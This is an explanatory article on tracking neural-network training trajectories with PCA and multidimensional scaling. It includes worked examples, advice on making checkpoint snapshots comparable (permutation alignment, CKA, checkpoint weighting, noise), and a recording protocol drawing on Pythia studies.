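# Tracking learning dynamics across training checkpoints with dimensionality reduction

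## What it means to follow training in a few dimensions

Dimensionality reduction is a family of statistical methods that replace long lists of numbers with short ones while preserving chosen relations between the lists. Researchers use it to draw a neural network's training run, in which millions or billions of numbers change, as a path on a page. The same methods work for an AI agent that someone questions repeatedly while it is in use. It can be hard to tell whether the path's bends and loops correspond to anything that happened in the model, because several of these methods produce curved paths from almost any ordered series.

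### Checkpoints, snapshots and trajectories

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute its output. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error, or loss, on a batch of examples. Most training programs save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. A run is one training from start to finish. Researchers use "seeds" to mean runs that differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of the data.

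A snapshot is whatever a researcher records about the model at one time: the weights, the internal activations, the predicted probabilities or the written answers. All of these except the weights also require a probe set, a fixed list of inputs given to every checkpoint. The snapshots of one run, in order of time, form its trajectory, a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per recorded number. This table can be wide even for a small model. In *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, Lorch (2016) recorded 1,000 snapshots of a small image classifier, each containing 145,578 weights.

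A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from the final model of a shorter run. *EvoLM* (2025) compared language models trained on 20 and 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), each through its own complete learning-rate schedule, with checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run at the same token counts. The intermediate checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and mathematical reasoning. A trajectory therefore describes the states one run passes through, and its middle points are a poor guide to where a shorter run would have ended.

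### Why the loss curve is not enough

The usual record of training is the loss curve, which plots the average error at each step. One number per checkpoint cannot show whether a model improved a little on all of the data or a lot on a small part of it.

Averaging the loss hides sudden changes when many of them happen at different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers and measured the loss on each output token every 20 steps. They first grouped tokens by the shape of their loss curves. The groups matched the digit positions, but the curves alone did not isolate the tokens that need a carried 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. They then split each token's loss change into contributions from different directions of movement in weight space, and the share in the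 best group rose to 97%. More than a third of the new groups changed abruptly after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. The models in this work are small.

Gains and losses can also cancel. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measure this with

D = 1 − |sum of the changes in token loss| / sum of the absolute changes.

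If one token's loss falls by 1.0 and another's rises by 0.9, the average falls by only 0.05, and D, which measures this cancellation, is about 0.95. In the language models studied, which had 14 to 472 million parameters, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95 early in training, when the fall in loss abruptly slowed. Over the same period, the average size of a token's change fell from 0.75 to 0.5. The loss curve shows only the combined slowdown, but increased cancellation reduced the rate of improvement by a factor of 10, and smaller token changes reduced it by a factor of only 1.5.

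Even a visible bump in the loss curve can have more than one cause. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* that a language model's loss rises when a batch contains gibberish, and also when the model develops the ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

### Stable, recurring and anomalous regimes

People readily use words such as "phase" and "plateau" to describe a plotted path, so it helps to define regimes by measurements that do not depend on the plot. Let d be the distance between two snapshots in the full table, and let ε be the measurement noise. A researcher can estimate ε by measuring the same checkpoint or agent twice, for instance by sampling its answers again.

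A *stable regime* is a stretch of training in which successive snapshots lie no more than ε apart. Whether a stretch qualifies depends on how often checkpoints are saved. Checkpoints saved close together will look stable in almost any run, and a slow drift can pass the test at every step while covering a long distance in total. Comparing the first and last snapshots of the stretch catches the drift. A perfectly flat path can also be a sign of a loading error. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) reports that a flat trajectory revealed such an error when loading checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open language models released by the research group EleutherAI. The software had silently returned the same weights each time, so eight supposed checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model were all copies of the final one.

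A *recurring regime* is a state that the trajectory leaves and later re-enters. This means that some snapshot lies within ε of an earlier one, and at least one snapshot between them lies farther away. These distances must be measured in the full space. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) applies principal component analysis to dialogues of language-model agents and finds that some models settle into a terminal phase while others keep cycling through earlier phases. The two plotted components explain 8.7% and 7.4% of the variance, so two dialogue states could coincide in the plot and still differ in the components that explain the other 84%. A separate model labeled the phases by reading the transcripts, which supports the cycling better than a loop in the plot would.

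An *anomalous regime* is a snapshot, stretch or run outside the spread of comparable ones, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as comparable. For a single snapshot, its neighbours in the same run are often enough. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) decoded internal states of Pythia-1B from step 47,000 with the output matrices of later checkpoints. The prediction error was 2.50 with the matrix from step 102,000, jumped to 5.55 at step 116,000 and fell back to 2.95 at step 130,000. The 160-million-parameter Pythia had no such spike, so the most likely explanation is a defect in one released checkpoint rather than an event in learning.

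It is natural to compare a whole run with runs from other seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) standardised final accuracy on four tasks across ten seeds of each model size and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the mean. The two flagged runs were both at 410 million parameters, and they were also the only runs with spikes in their loss.

### Principal component analysis and classical multidimensional scaling

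Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the table of snapshots and proceeds as follows.

- **Centre.** Subtract from each column its mean over all checkpoints. The centred table X then holds each snapshot's departure from the run's average state.
- **Decompose.** Find the direction along which the centred snapshots have the largest sum of squares, then the direction at right angles to it with the largest remaining sum, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix XᵀX. Each eigenvalue is the sum of squares along its direction, and dividing it by the total gives the component's explained variance.
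- **Project.** Multiply each centred snapshot by the first two or three directions to get its coordinates on the page.

When the snapshots are of weights, XᵀX has one row and one column per weight, so for Lorch's classifier it would be a 145,578 × 145,578 matrix. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) instead use XXᵀ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues but only one row and one column per snapshot. Each entry of XXᵀ is the inner product of two centred snapshots.

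Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) arrives at the same kind of matrix from the other side. Torgerson introduced it in 1952, and Gower later reformulated it as principal coordinate analysis. It needs only a table of distances between snapshots. The squared distance between two points equals the squared length of the first, plus the squared length of the second, minus twice their inner product. Double-centring removes the two lengths. With r(i) for the mean of row i in the table of squared distances and m for the mean of the whole table, the new entries are

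b(i, j) = −½ [d²(i, j) − r(i) − r(j) + m].

The eigenvectors of this matrix, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the coordinates.

If the distances are ordinary straight-line distances between the snapshots, b equals XXᵀ. PCA and classical MDS then give the same points, up to mirror images, as Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2020) prove in *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap*. The methods differ when a researcher uses another distance, such as one between predicted probabilities. There may then be no set of points in ordinary space with those distances, in which case some eigenvalues are negative. The standard procedure drops these eigenvalues, and their size indicates how roughly the picture represents the distances.

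*Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (De las Heras Santos, Falcó and Muñoz Almaraz, 2026) gives a reason to keep double-centring even so. Among all symmetric matrices compatible with the given squared distances, the double-centred one is the smallest in every norm that depends only on singular values, though other matrices tie with it in some of these norms. This justifies the choice of matrix but does not make a two-dimensional plot of it accurate.

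### Four checkpoints worked by hand

For example, a model with three probe inputs and four checkpoints might start with a loss of 3 on every input, then learn one more input by each later checkpoint, lowering that input's loss to 1.

| Checkpoint | Losses | Mean loss | Centred losses | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
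| 2 | 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 | −0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 | −0.5, −1, 0.5 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | −0.5, −1, −1.5 | −1.71 | 0.71 | −0.29 |

The column means are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and subtracting them gives the matrix of centred losses, X. XᵀX has the rows (3, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 3). Its eigenvalues are 6.83, 2 and 1.17, which add up to 10, so the components explain 68%, 20% and 12% of the variance. The first direction is (0.50, 0.71, 0.50), roughly an average of the three losses. The second is (0.71, 0, −0.71), the difference between the first input and the third. For checkpoint 1, the first coordinate is 1.5 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 1.71.

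Classical MDS gives the same result. The squared distance is 4 between neighbouring checkpoints, 8 between checkpoints two steps apart and 12 between the first and the last. The row means are 6, 4, 4 and 6, and the overall mean is 5. For the first and last checkpoints, double-centring gives −½ (12 − 6 − 6 + 5) = −2.5, which equals the inner product of their centred losses.

In the two-dimensional plot, the four points (1.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) and (−1.71, 0.71) form a U. The model learned one item per step at a constant pace, and its mean loss fell in a straight line, but a reader who saw only the plot might infer a descent, a transition and a recovery. The curve appears because each step changes a different input and is therefore at right angles to all the earlier steps. Three such steps need three dimensions, and projecting them onto two produces an arc.

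Flattening also distorts the step lengths. All three steps have length 2 in the full space, but they measure 1.73, 1.41 and 1.73 in the plot, so training appears to slow in the middle. The first and last checkpoints have the same value on the second component, 0.71, even though they are further apart than any other pair.

A bend by itself is therefore not evidence of a phase change. In every successful run that Lorch plotted, the first component rose steadily while the second rose and then fell, usually turning near the halfway point. This is the U from the example turned upside down, and the difference doesn't matter because the sign of a component is arbitrary. A random walk in many dimensions traces similar curves. Statisticians already knew the shape from other kinds of data. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses it in roll-call votes of the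 United States House of Representatives, and psychologists knew it earlier as the Guttman effect.

Some bends coincide with real changes. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on modular addition, a task on which models often memorise the training examples long before they generalise. The path of the model's losses turned where the validation loss dropped sharply. The drop in validation loss identifies the change here, and the turn in the path is consistent with it.

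### From plots of weights to public suites of checkpoints

Plotting training in a few dimensions predates modern deep learning. In *Visualization of learning in multilayer perceptron networks using principal component analysis*, Gallagher and Downs (2003) used PCA to display the learning trajectories of small networks. In 2014 Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe plotted the loss along the straight line from initial to final weights, together with the path's distance from that line. Lorch objected that this makes all deviations of the same size look identical, and in 2016 applied PCA to the weights to preserve more of the path's shape. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) plots such paths over contours of the loss and labels each axis with the share of variation it captures. In 2018 Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein asked how much of the pattern usually seen in these plots a random walk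 would reproduce.

Lorch also wondered whether several runs could share one set of axes. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) places many networks in a joint embedding with shared axes, using their predictions instead of their weights. New networks can be added to the embedding later.

Public checkpoints let people who could not train large models themselves do this work. Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints: the starting point, every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs across five model sizes, for a total of about 7,000 checkpoints over ten seeds per size. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about twenty checkpoints from each of nine models in the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families.

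The spacing between checkpoints limits what such suites can reveal. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), OLMo-3 has a checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens, while Apertus, another open model, has one every 210 billion. That interval is about two thirds of Pythia's entire training. In the Pythia models, He et al. found that the output matrix reorganises between steps 512 and 1,600, which is within the first 3.4 billion tokens. A suite whose first checkpoint comes later would miss this change.

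### The order of the work

1. Choose what to record and fix the probe set before looking at any results.
2. Load every checkpoint and confirm that the weights differ from one file to the next.
3. Measure some checkpoints or agents twice to estimate the noise.
4. Build the table of snapshots, or the table of distances between them, with all the runs to be compared in it.
5. Compute one joint embedding, and report the explained variance of each component with the plot.
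6. Put a null model, such as a random walk or a learner with a constant pace, through the same procedure and compare the shapes.
7. Mark stable, recurring and anomalous regimes from distances in the full space, using other seeds where they exist.
8. Check each marked regime against a measurement that played no part in the embedding, such as accuracy on a separate test.

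## Recording snapshots that can be compared

An embedding turns differences between rows of the snapshot table into distances in a plot. Those distances describe the model only if each column means the same thing in every row. If someone edits a prompt halfway through, or puts the weights of two seeds into the same columns, the software still draws a path, but it may show more change than actually occurred. These faults are usually easy to prevent but harder to repair once the checkpoints are gone or the agent has changed.

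### Four kinds of snapshot

| Snapshot | Cost per checkpoint | Access needed | What makes two snapshots comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage only: 0.8 GB for 410 million weights at two bytes each | The checkpoint files | Same architecture, same order of hidden units |
| Activations | One pass over the probe set; 768 numbers per input and layer in Pythia-160M | The files, and code that exposes the layers | Same inputs, layer and token positions, same axes |
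| Predictions or losses | One pass over the probe set; as little as one number per item | The model's output probabilities | Same inputs, same correct answers, same unit of scoring |
| Written answers | One generated text per question, with repeats | Permission to send questions | Same prompts, sampling settings and text encoder |

Weights require no computation, but they take up storage space. All 154 checkpoints of Pythia-410M come to about 126 GB, and those of the 12-billion-parameter model to about 3.7 TB. The other three kinds of snapshot require running every probe item through every checkpoint, which can limit how much of a run a researcher examines. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used seven evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints for most of its experiments because evaluating all of them would have taken too much compute. The first of the seven comes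 after 23 million training sequences, near step 22,500, so these experiments don't cover the first 15% of training.

Snapshots further down the table require less access to the model but put more processing between the model and the numbers. Written answers vary with random sampling, and how similar they appear depends on the text encoder. Weights are exact, but two networks that behave identically can have very different weights.

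For most questions about what a model has learned, the loss on each probe item is a good default, since it gives the same columns for any seed, size or architecture. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) trained 18 language models on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each of a transformer, a recurrent network and a state-space model. The weights of these architectures have no columns in common, but all 18 models assign a probability to the same word in the same sentence. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher across seeds and architectures.

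### Same inputs, same prompt, same scoring

The probe set must stay fixed, and so must every step that turns a probe item into a recorded number. Tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads, often cause trouble when the runs come from different model families. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 0.01, which is a loss of 4.6. If one tokenizer keeps the word whole and the other splits it in two, the loss per token is 4.6 for the first model and 2.3 for the second. Michaelov and colleagues avoided this by testing only words that were a single token for every model.

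Prompt format matters in the same way. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested models for gender bias. They had to rewrite a benchmark designed for older systems as a multiple-choice question, and they took the pronoun with the higher log-probability as the model's answer. A different template or rule for picking the answer would have produced different scores. If the format changes partway through a recording, all runs jump at the same point in the order of measurement, even if they are at different stages of training. Scoring a few old checkpoints again in the new format tests for this. Since the model is the same, any difference comes from the format.

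Scoring can also make a gradual change look abrupt. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its accuracy on that question goes from 0 to 1. If this happens on many questions at once, an embedding of right and wrong answers shows a jump that an embedding of probabilities would not.

### Identical networks with distant weights

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and the output ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden unit has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1. The second has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight −1. Written as one list, the weights are

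(1, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1).

Now swap the two hidden units, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. The list becomes

(0, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1),

and the output is the same for every possible input. The difference between the lists is (1, −1, −1, 1, 2, −2). Its squares add up to 12, so the two weight vectors lie √12 ≈ 3.46 apart. Each vector has length 2, which means that each network is closer to a network of zeros than to its own double. Halfway between them are the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and this network outputs 0 whatever the input.

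The same holds for every hidden layer of an ordinary network. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, write the general rule as

Wᵢ′ = Pᵢ Wᵢ Pᵢ₋₁ᵀ and bᵢ′ = Pᵢ bᵢ,

where Wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and biases of layer i, and Pᵢ is a permutation matrix that reorders its units. The inputs and outputs keep their order. A layer of ten units has 3.6 million equivalent orderings. ReLU networks have a further freedom, since doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

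Within one run, each unit usually keeps its place from one checkpoint to the next because training changes the weights in small steps. Runs with different seeds, however, start from unrelated random weights, so unit 17 of one network need not correspond to unit 17 of the other. Starting both runs from the same random weights does not always solve this. According to earlier work that Sharma and colleagues review, runs with different data orders reliably end up in the same region of weight space only if they separate after some shared training. The shared portion needed was about 3% of training for one small image classifier and 20% for a larger one.

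When coordinates don't match across seeds, the leading components of a weight embedding tend to separate the runs, which never seem to approach the same place. A simple control is to shuffle the hidden units of one run, using the same shuffle for all its checkpoints, and repeat the embedding. Shuffling doesn't change the function the network computes at any checkpoint, so any change in the distance between the runs comes from the coordinates.

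### Matching units

One remedy is to look for the permutation of hidden units that brings two networks closest together. A correct permutation discards only the arbitrary numbering of the units. Weight matching compares the networks' weights, and activation matching compares the outputs of their hidden units on the same inputs. On the two-unit network, either method finds the swap and reduces the distance from 3.46 to 0.

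Sharma and colleagues tested whether a single permutation can align two whole training runs. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and computed the permutation from the final networks. They then measured the error barrier, which is the most that error rises above a weighted average of the two networks' errors along the straight line between their weights. The barrier between the trained networks was about 70% without alignment. It was 3–8% at every point in training when they also applied the final permutation to both runs' earlier checkpoints.

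Permutations computed from the early checkpoints did much worse. Weight matching failed before roughly epoch 80, apparently because it relies on large weights that appear late in training. A trajectory should therefore use one permutation, computed at the end of the run, for every checkpoint. Matching each checkpoint separately could also change the permutation between checkpoints, which would make the path jump.

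Matching has two other limits. A low barrier means that loss rises little along the line between two networks, but the networks can still be far apart, so aligned runs may not coincide in the plot. Matching also works better for pairs than for groups. When Sharma and colleagues aligned networks A and B to a third network, C, the barrier between A and B stayed much higher than after direct alignment, though it shrank as the networks got wider. Ten seeds aligned to one reference run may therefore not be well aligned with each other.

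Matching has also been slow to work on the models that most people now want to study. *BUMP* (2026) recounts that the first successes needed layer normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, and that a demonstration for transformers came only in 2025. That demonstration, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), connected independently trained GPT-2 models by allowing rotations and other invertible maps as well as permutations. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to models that send each input through only some of their parts. Someone who controls the training can also stop neurons from being interchangeable in the first place. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes networks that do this by fixing part of each neuron's weights.

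### Rotating activations, comparing their geometry, or using outputs

Procrustes alignment aligns the activations X and Y of two networks on the same probe inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit, each column centred on its mean. It finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises the sum of the squared entries of X − YQ. The singular value decomposition YᵀX = USVᵀ gives the solution, Q = UVᵀ. Permutations are a special case of Q, so Procrustes alignment also undoes the swap in the two-unit network. It discards more information than matching does, because it treats activations that differ by any rotation or reflection as equivalent. It is unsuitable for aligning checkpoints one by one within a single run, because it would remove rotations that training produced.

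Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the search for a rotation. It compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in the two networks:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two patterns are the same up to scale, as they are for the swapped network. CKA works for networks with different numbers of units, but it discards the axes and the overall size of the activations. It returns one similarity for each pair of snapshots, and a researcher who wants a picture has to convert these similarities into distances and use MDS.

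Both methods make pure noise look similar when the probe set is small. Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers for 50 inputs and 1,000 units. Fifty random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the two sets of points have nearly the same shape. The best rotation removes about 99% of the squared distance between them. CKA on such noise is about p/(n + p) for n inputs and p units, which is about 0.95 for 50 inputs and 0.17 for 5,000. For real data, recomputing CKA after shuffling the order of one network's inputs gives a baseline. Some versions of the CKA formula also correct for this bias.

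Comparing outputs avoids hidden coordinates, but it discards how the network reaches its answer and any difference that does not show up on the probe set. Outputs can also vary a great deal between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how closely each Pythia seed's multiple-choice answers agreed with those of seed 0, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000. This is much less agreement than Michaelov and colleagues found in word probabilities, partly because a small shift in probability can flip a close choice. The order of the hidden units does not affect either measure, but recording answers would give very different relative distances between the same seeds than recording word probabilities would.

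### How far Pythia seeds share their axes

Procrustes alignment and CKA assume that individual axes carry no information. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 12 language models. They gave the models 627 sentences and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because its activations were often orders of magnitude larger than the rest and had inflated the results.

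Using 60% of the sentences, they matched each unit in one model to the most strongly correlated unit in another. They then measured the correlation of the same pairs on held-out sentences, so that chance matches would not raise the score. Next, they rotated one model's activations at random and repeated the matching. A rotation preserves all distances between sentences, so the score should stay the same if the axes are arbitrary. Finally, they searched for the rotation that gave the highest score.

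With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference of 0.021 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027 and was positive in all 12 pairs. A second seed of Pythia-160M had the highest correlation with the reference, 0.30, but its correlation fell by about as much under rotation. The best rotation scored far higher than the original axes in every case.

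Even between seeds of the same model, a unit's best match shares only about 9% of its variance (0.30²), so it makes no sense to put the raw activations of two seeds in the same columns. Random rotation lowers these correlations only slightly, so methods that ignore rotation lose a small but real amount of information, at least by this measure.

De Varda and colleagues also followed pairs of Pythia seeds through training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters and 29 checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 at step 0, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The seeds' small tendency to share axes therefore develops during training, mostly after about step 30,000.

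The choice of measure affected the shape of the curve as well as its height. In the four larger models, unit-by-unit agreement between seeds peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, fell, and partly recovered. In the 160- and 410-million-parameter models, the score from representational similarity analysis, which like CKA compares patterns of distances and ignores rotation, rose throughout training. On the same checkpoints, the seeds therefore seem to converge and then partly diverge under the first measure, but only to converge under the second. A turning point that depends on the choice of measure needs other evidence before it counts as an event in training.

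### Steps, tokens and progress

Comparing two runs at the same point in training requires a shared measure of progress. Training steps work only if each step covers the same amount of data, which was not the case in the first release of Pythia. The 160-million, 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models were trained on batches of 4 million tokens and the other sizes on batches of 2 million, so update 10,000 came after about 42 billion tokens in some models and 21 billion in others. The learning rate also fell to 10% of its starting value in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but to zero in the two largest. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite with uniform settings and replaced the public files in March 2023. The old version is still available under another name, and checkpoints with the same step number in the two versions can differ in how much data the model has seen.

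Tokens are usually the better choice, but two runs with equal token counts may not have trained on the same amount of new text. Biderman and colleagues trained each model size a second time on a version of the data with near-duplicates removed. That version contains only 207 billion tokens, so these runs start to repeat it at around step 98,700, while the standard runs are still training on new text.

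Comparing runs by the wrong measure of training progress (steps when it should be tokens, for example) shifts the points along each path but doesn't change the path's shape. If two runs trace the same curve but one always seems ahead, plotting the first component against tokens and then against steps often shows whether the measure is the cause. A third measure, which suits runs that learn at different speeds, uses the model's own probabilities to track its progress towards correct predictions.

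### Checkpoint spacing acts as a weight

PCA gives every row of the table the same weight, so the stretch of training with the most checkpoints has the most influence. Of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, only 11 come from step 512 or earlier. The other 143 come from step 1,000 or later, and 77 of those come from after step 66,000. The average snapshot, which PCA subtracts from every row, therefore lies among the late ones.

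A simplified example shows how much the choice of checkpoints matters. Suppose a model moves one unit in one direction between steps 512 and 1,000, and then one unit at right angles to it, at a constant pace, between steps 1,000 and 143,000. With all 154 checkpoints, the early direction accounts for 41% of the total variance and the late direction for 59%. If the researcher keeps only the first 11 checkpoints and steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000, the early direction accounts for 84% of the variance, even though the model followed the same path.

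The early change in this example happens between two neighbouring checkpoints. A change complete by step 32 shows up even less in the full table, because only six checkpoints come before it. An unweighted PCA of the Pythia suite mostly describes late training, so a reorganisation in the first thousand steps can end up in a minor component that is left out of the plots.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, compared checkpoint spacings on real training runs. They trained small transformers for 150,000 steps to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt, and used 2,203 checkpoints, some spaced every 100 steps and others spaced logarithmically. The logarithmic checkpoints alone gave much the same results as the full set, while those taken every 100 steps gave fairly different results, even though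 they made up two thirds of the total.

Any spacing of checkpoints affects the PCA result, so the time scale should be chosen deliberately, and each checkpoint weighted by the interval it represents on that scale. This interval is half the gap to the previous checkpoint plus half the gap to the next. The weights are used to compute the mean that PCA subtracts and to scale each centred row by √w. Step 0 has no logarithm, so its position on a logarithmic scale has to be chosen separately. If a bend appears with logarithmic weights but not with linear ones, the write-up should include both plots.

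### Noise smaller than movement

Noise adds up over columns. If each of p columns has independent noise with standard deviation s, two measurements of an unchanged model lie about s√(2p) apart. With 1,000 columns and s = 0.1, that distance is about 4.5. A real shift of 0.1 in every column is a distance of only about 3.2, so it would be hard to see from a single pair of snapshots.

The angle between successive movements shows whether noise dominates. If the snapshots only scatter around a fixed state, each movement tends to undo the last, and the average cosine of the angle is about −0.5. A random walk gives about 0, and steady movement gives a positive value. These values apply in the full space, and the calculation takes one line of code.

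The source of noise depends on the kind of snapshot. An agent's written answers vary from one sample to the next, so they need repeated sampling. Losses are almost exactly reproducible, so measuring a checkpoint twice would give a noise estimate near zero and make every stretch of training look like movement. For losses, the more important sources are the choice of probe items and random variation in training, since each checkpoint depends on the last few batches. A researcher can estimate the effect of item choice by splitting the probe set in half and comparing the two paths.

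Jitter between checkpoints can be large. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, varied by 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints. They also trained 20 such models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that fluctuated more at the end of a single run also varied more between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). Someone with only one run can therefore use it to judge which benchmarks are noisier, but not how much results will differ between seeds.

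They recommend averaging over neighbouring checkpoints and measuring probabilities instead of accuracy. Averaging makes anomalies harder to detect, because a spike in one checkpoint shrinks to a fifth of its height when averaged over five.

Researchers also often drop noisy probe items, which can predetermine the result. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi language model, computed for each benchmark the average change between successive checkpoints, the ratio of the mean score to its standard deviation, and the rank correlation between score and training step, then kept the benchmarks that tracked improvement reliably. This is sensible for monitoring progress, but in a trajectory study, choosing probe items whose scores rise with training will produce a first component that rises with training. It will also exclude items on which a model gets worse or returns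 to an earlier state. Items should be dropped only when repeated measurements disagree, regardless of how their scores change during training.

### One embedding for all runs

Separately fitted embeddings have different axes, even if the axes have the same labels in the plots. The learner in the previous section's worked example started with a loss of 3 on each of three inputs and learned them in the order 1, 2, 3. Suppose a second learner learns them in the order 3, 2, 1. At the second checkpoint, their losses are (1, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 1), which are 2.83 apart.

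Applying PCA to each run separately hides this. The distances within the two runs are the same, so both plots show the same U, though one may be upside down because the sign of each principal component is arbitrary. A reader could conclude that the two models learned in the same way or that they went in opposite directions, but the plots support neither conclusion.

With all eight snapshots in one table, all three column means are 2, and the components explain 57%, 33% and 10% of the variance. The coordinates are now as follows.

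| Checkpoint | Order 1, 2, 3 | Order 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.71, 0) | (1.71, 0) |
| 2 | (0.71, −1.41) | (0.71, 1.41) |
| 3 | (−0.71, −1.41) | (−0.71, 1.41) |
| 4 | (−1.71, 0) | (−1.71, 0) |

The paths start at the same point, curve apart in opposite directions and meet again at the end. At the second checkpoint, they are 2.83 apart in both the plot and the full space.

Rotations are harder to spot than flips. When two components explain nearly the same share of variance, a small change in the data can rotate both axes by any angle within their plane. Refitting the embedding with new checkpoints can have the same effect. To add snapshots to an existing plot, a researcher can subtract the old mean, project onto the old axes, and report how much of each new snapshot lies outside them.

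Carroll and colleagues built their joint table by giving every checkpoint of every model the same 512 input sequences and recording 16 predictions for each sequence. Each checkpoint became a row of 8,192 numbers, and they ran one PCA on the rows from all the models. As few as 16 sequences gave a similar picture. However, their inputs all came from one regression task. A probe set for a language model has to cover many unrelated skills, so it probably needs to be much larger.

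### Probe items that enter the training data

A model's loss on a text can fall because the model has become better at language or because it has just been trained on that text. If a probe item appears in a training batch, the loss in its column may drop suddenly at that step, and enough such items can bend the path.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) notes that Pythia has no official validation set. The standard models were trained on about 300 billion of the 334 billion tokens in their training corpus, the Pile. Roughly a tenth of the corpus was therefore never used in training, but identifying it requires the data loaders that Biderman and colleagues released. Michaelov and colleagues took a safer approach. They collected sentences from another source and removed any that appeared in the training data of any of their models.

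If it is too late to replace the items, comparing seeds can test whether reading an item caused a drop. The seeds that van der Wal and colleagues added to Pythia read the data in different orders, so a drop caused by reading the item should occur at a different step in each seed, while a drop from general improvement should stay at roughly the same step. Searching the batches for the document works better than searching for the exact training sequence, because the training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, and each seed packs them differently. Finding the step at which an item was read requires an accurate record of the data order. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia because its checkpoints may not have matched the recorded order.

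Probing an agent with a memory causes a similar problem, because the questions become part of its history. If the agent can look up its earlier answers, its new answers may be stable only because it is matching them to the old ones. Researchers should run each round of questions on a copy of the agent and then discard the copy.

### A recording protocol

1. **Freeze the probe set.** Store the items, prompts, correct answers and scoring code in one versioned file, and divide the items at random into two halves before the first measurement.
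2. **Search for the items in the training data.** Remove any that appear. If that is impossible, note the step at which each run reads them.
3. **Plan the checkpoints.** Save at doubling intervals early on and at even intervals later. At three or four points, save two extra checkpoints a few steps apart, to measure jitter where the model has had little time to learn.
4. **Label every row.** Record the run, seed, step, tokens seen, learning rate, software version and numerical precision, along with a checksum of the weights file. Two rows with the same checksum are the same model.
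5. **Measure in random order.** If the checkpoints go through the evaluation in shuffled order, a slow drift in the equipment or software becomes noise instead of a trend. Agents have to be measured in real time, so put the same questions to an unchanging reference model in every session.
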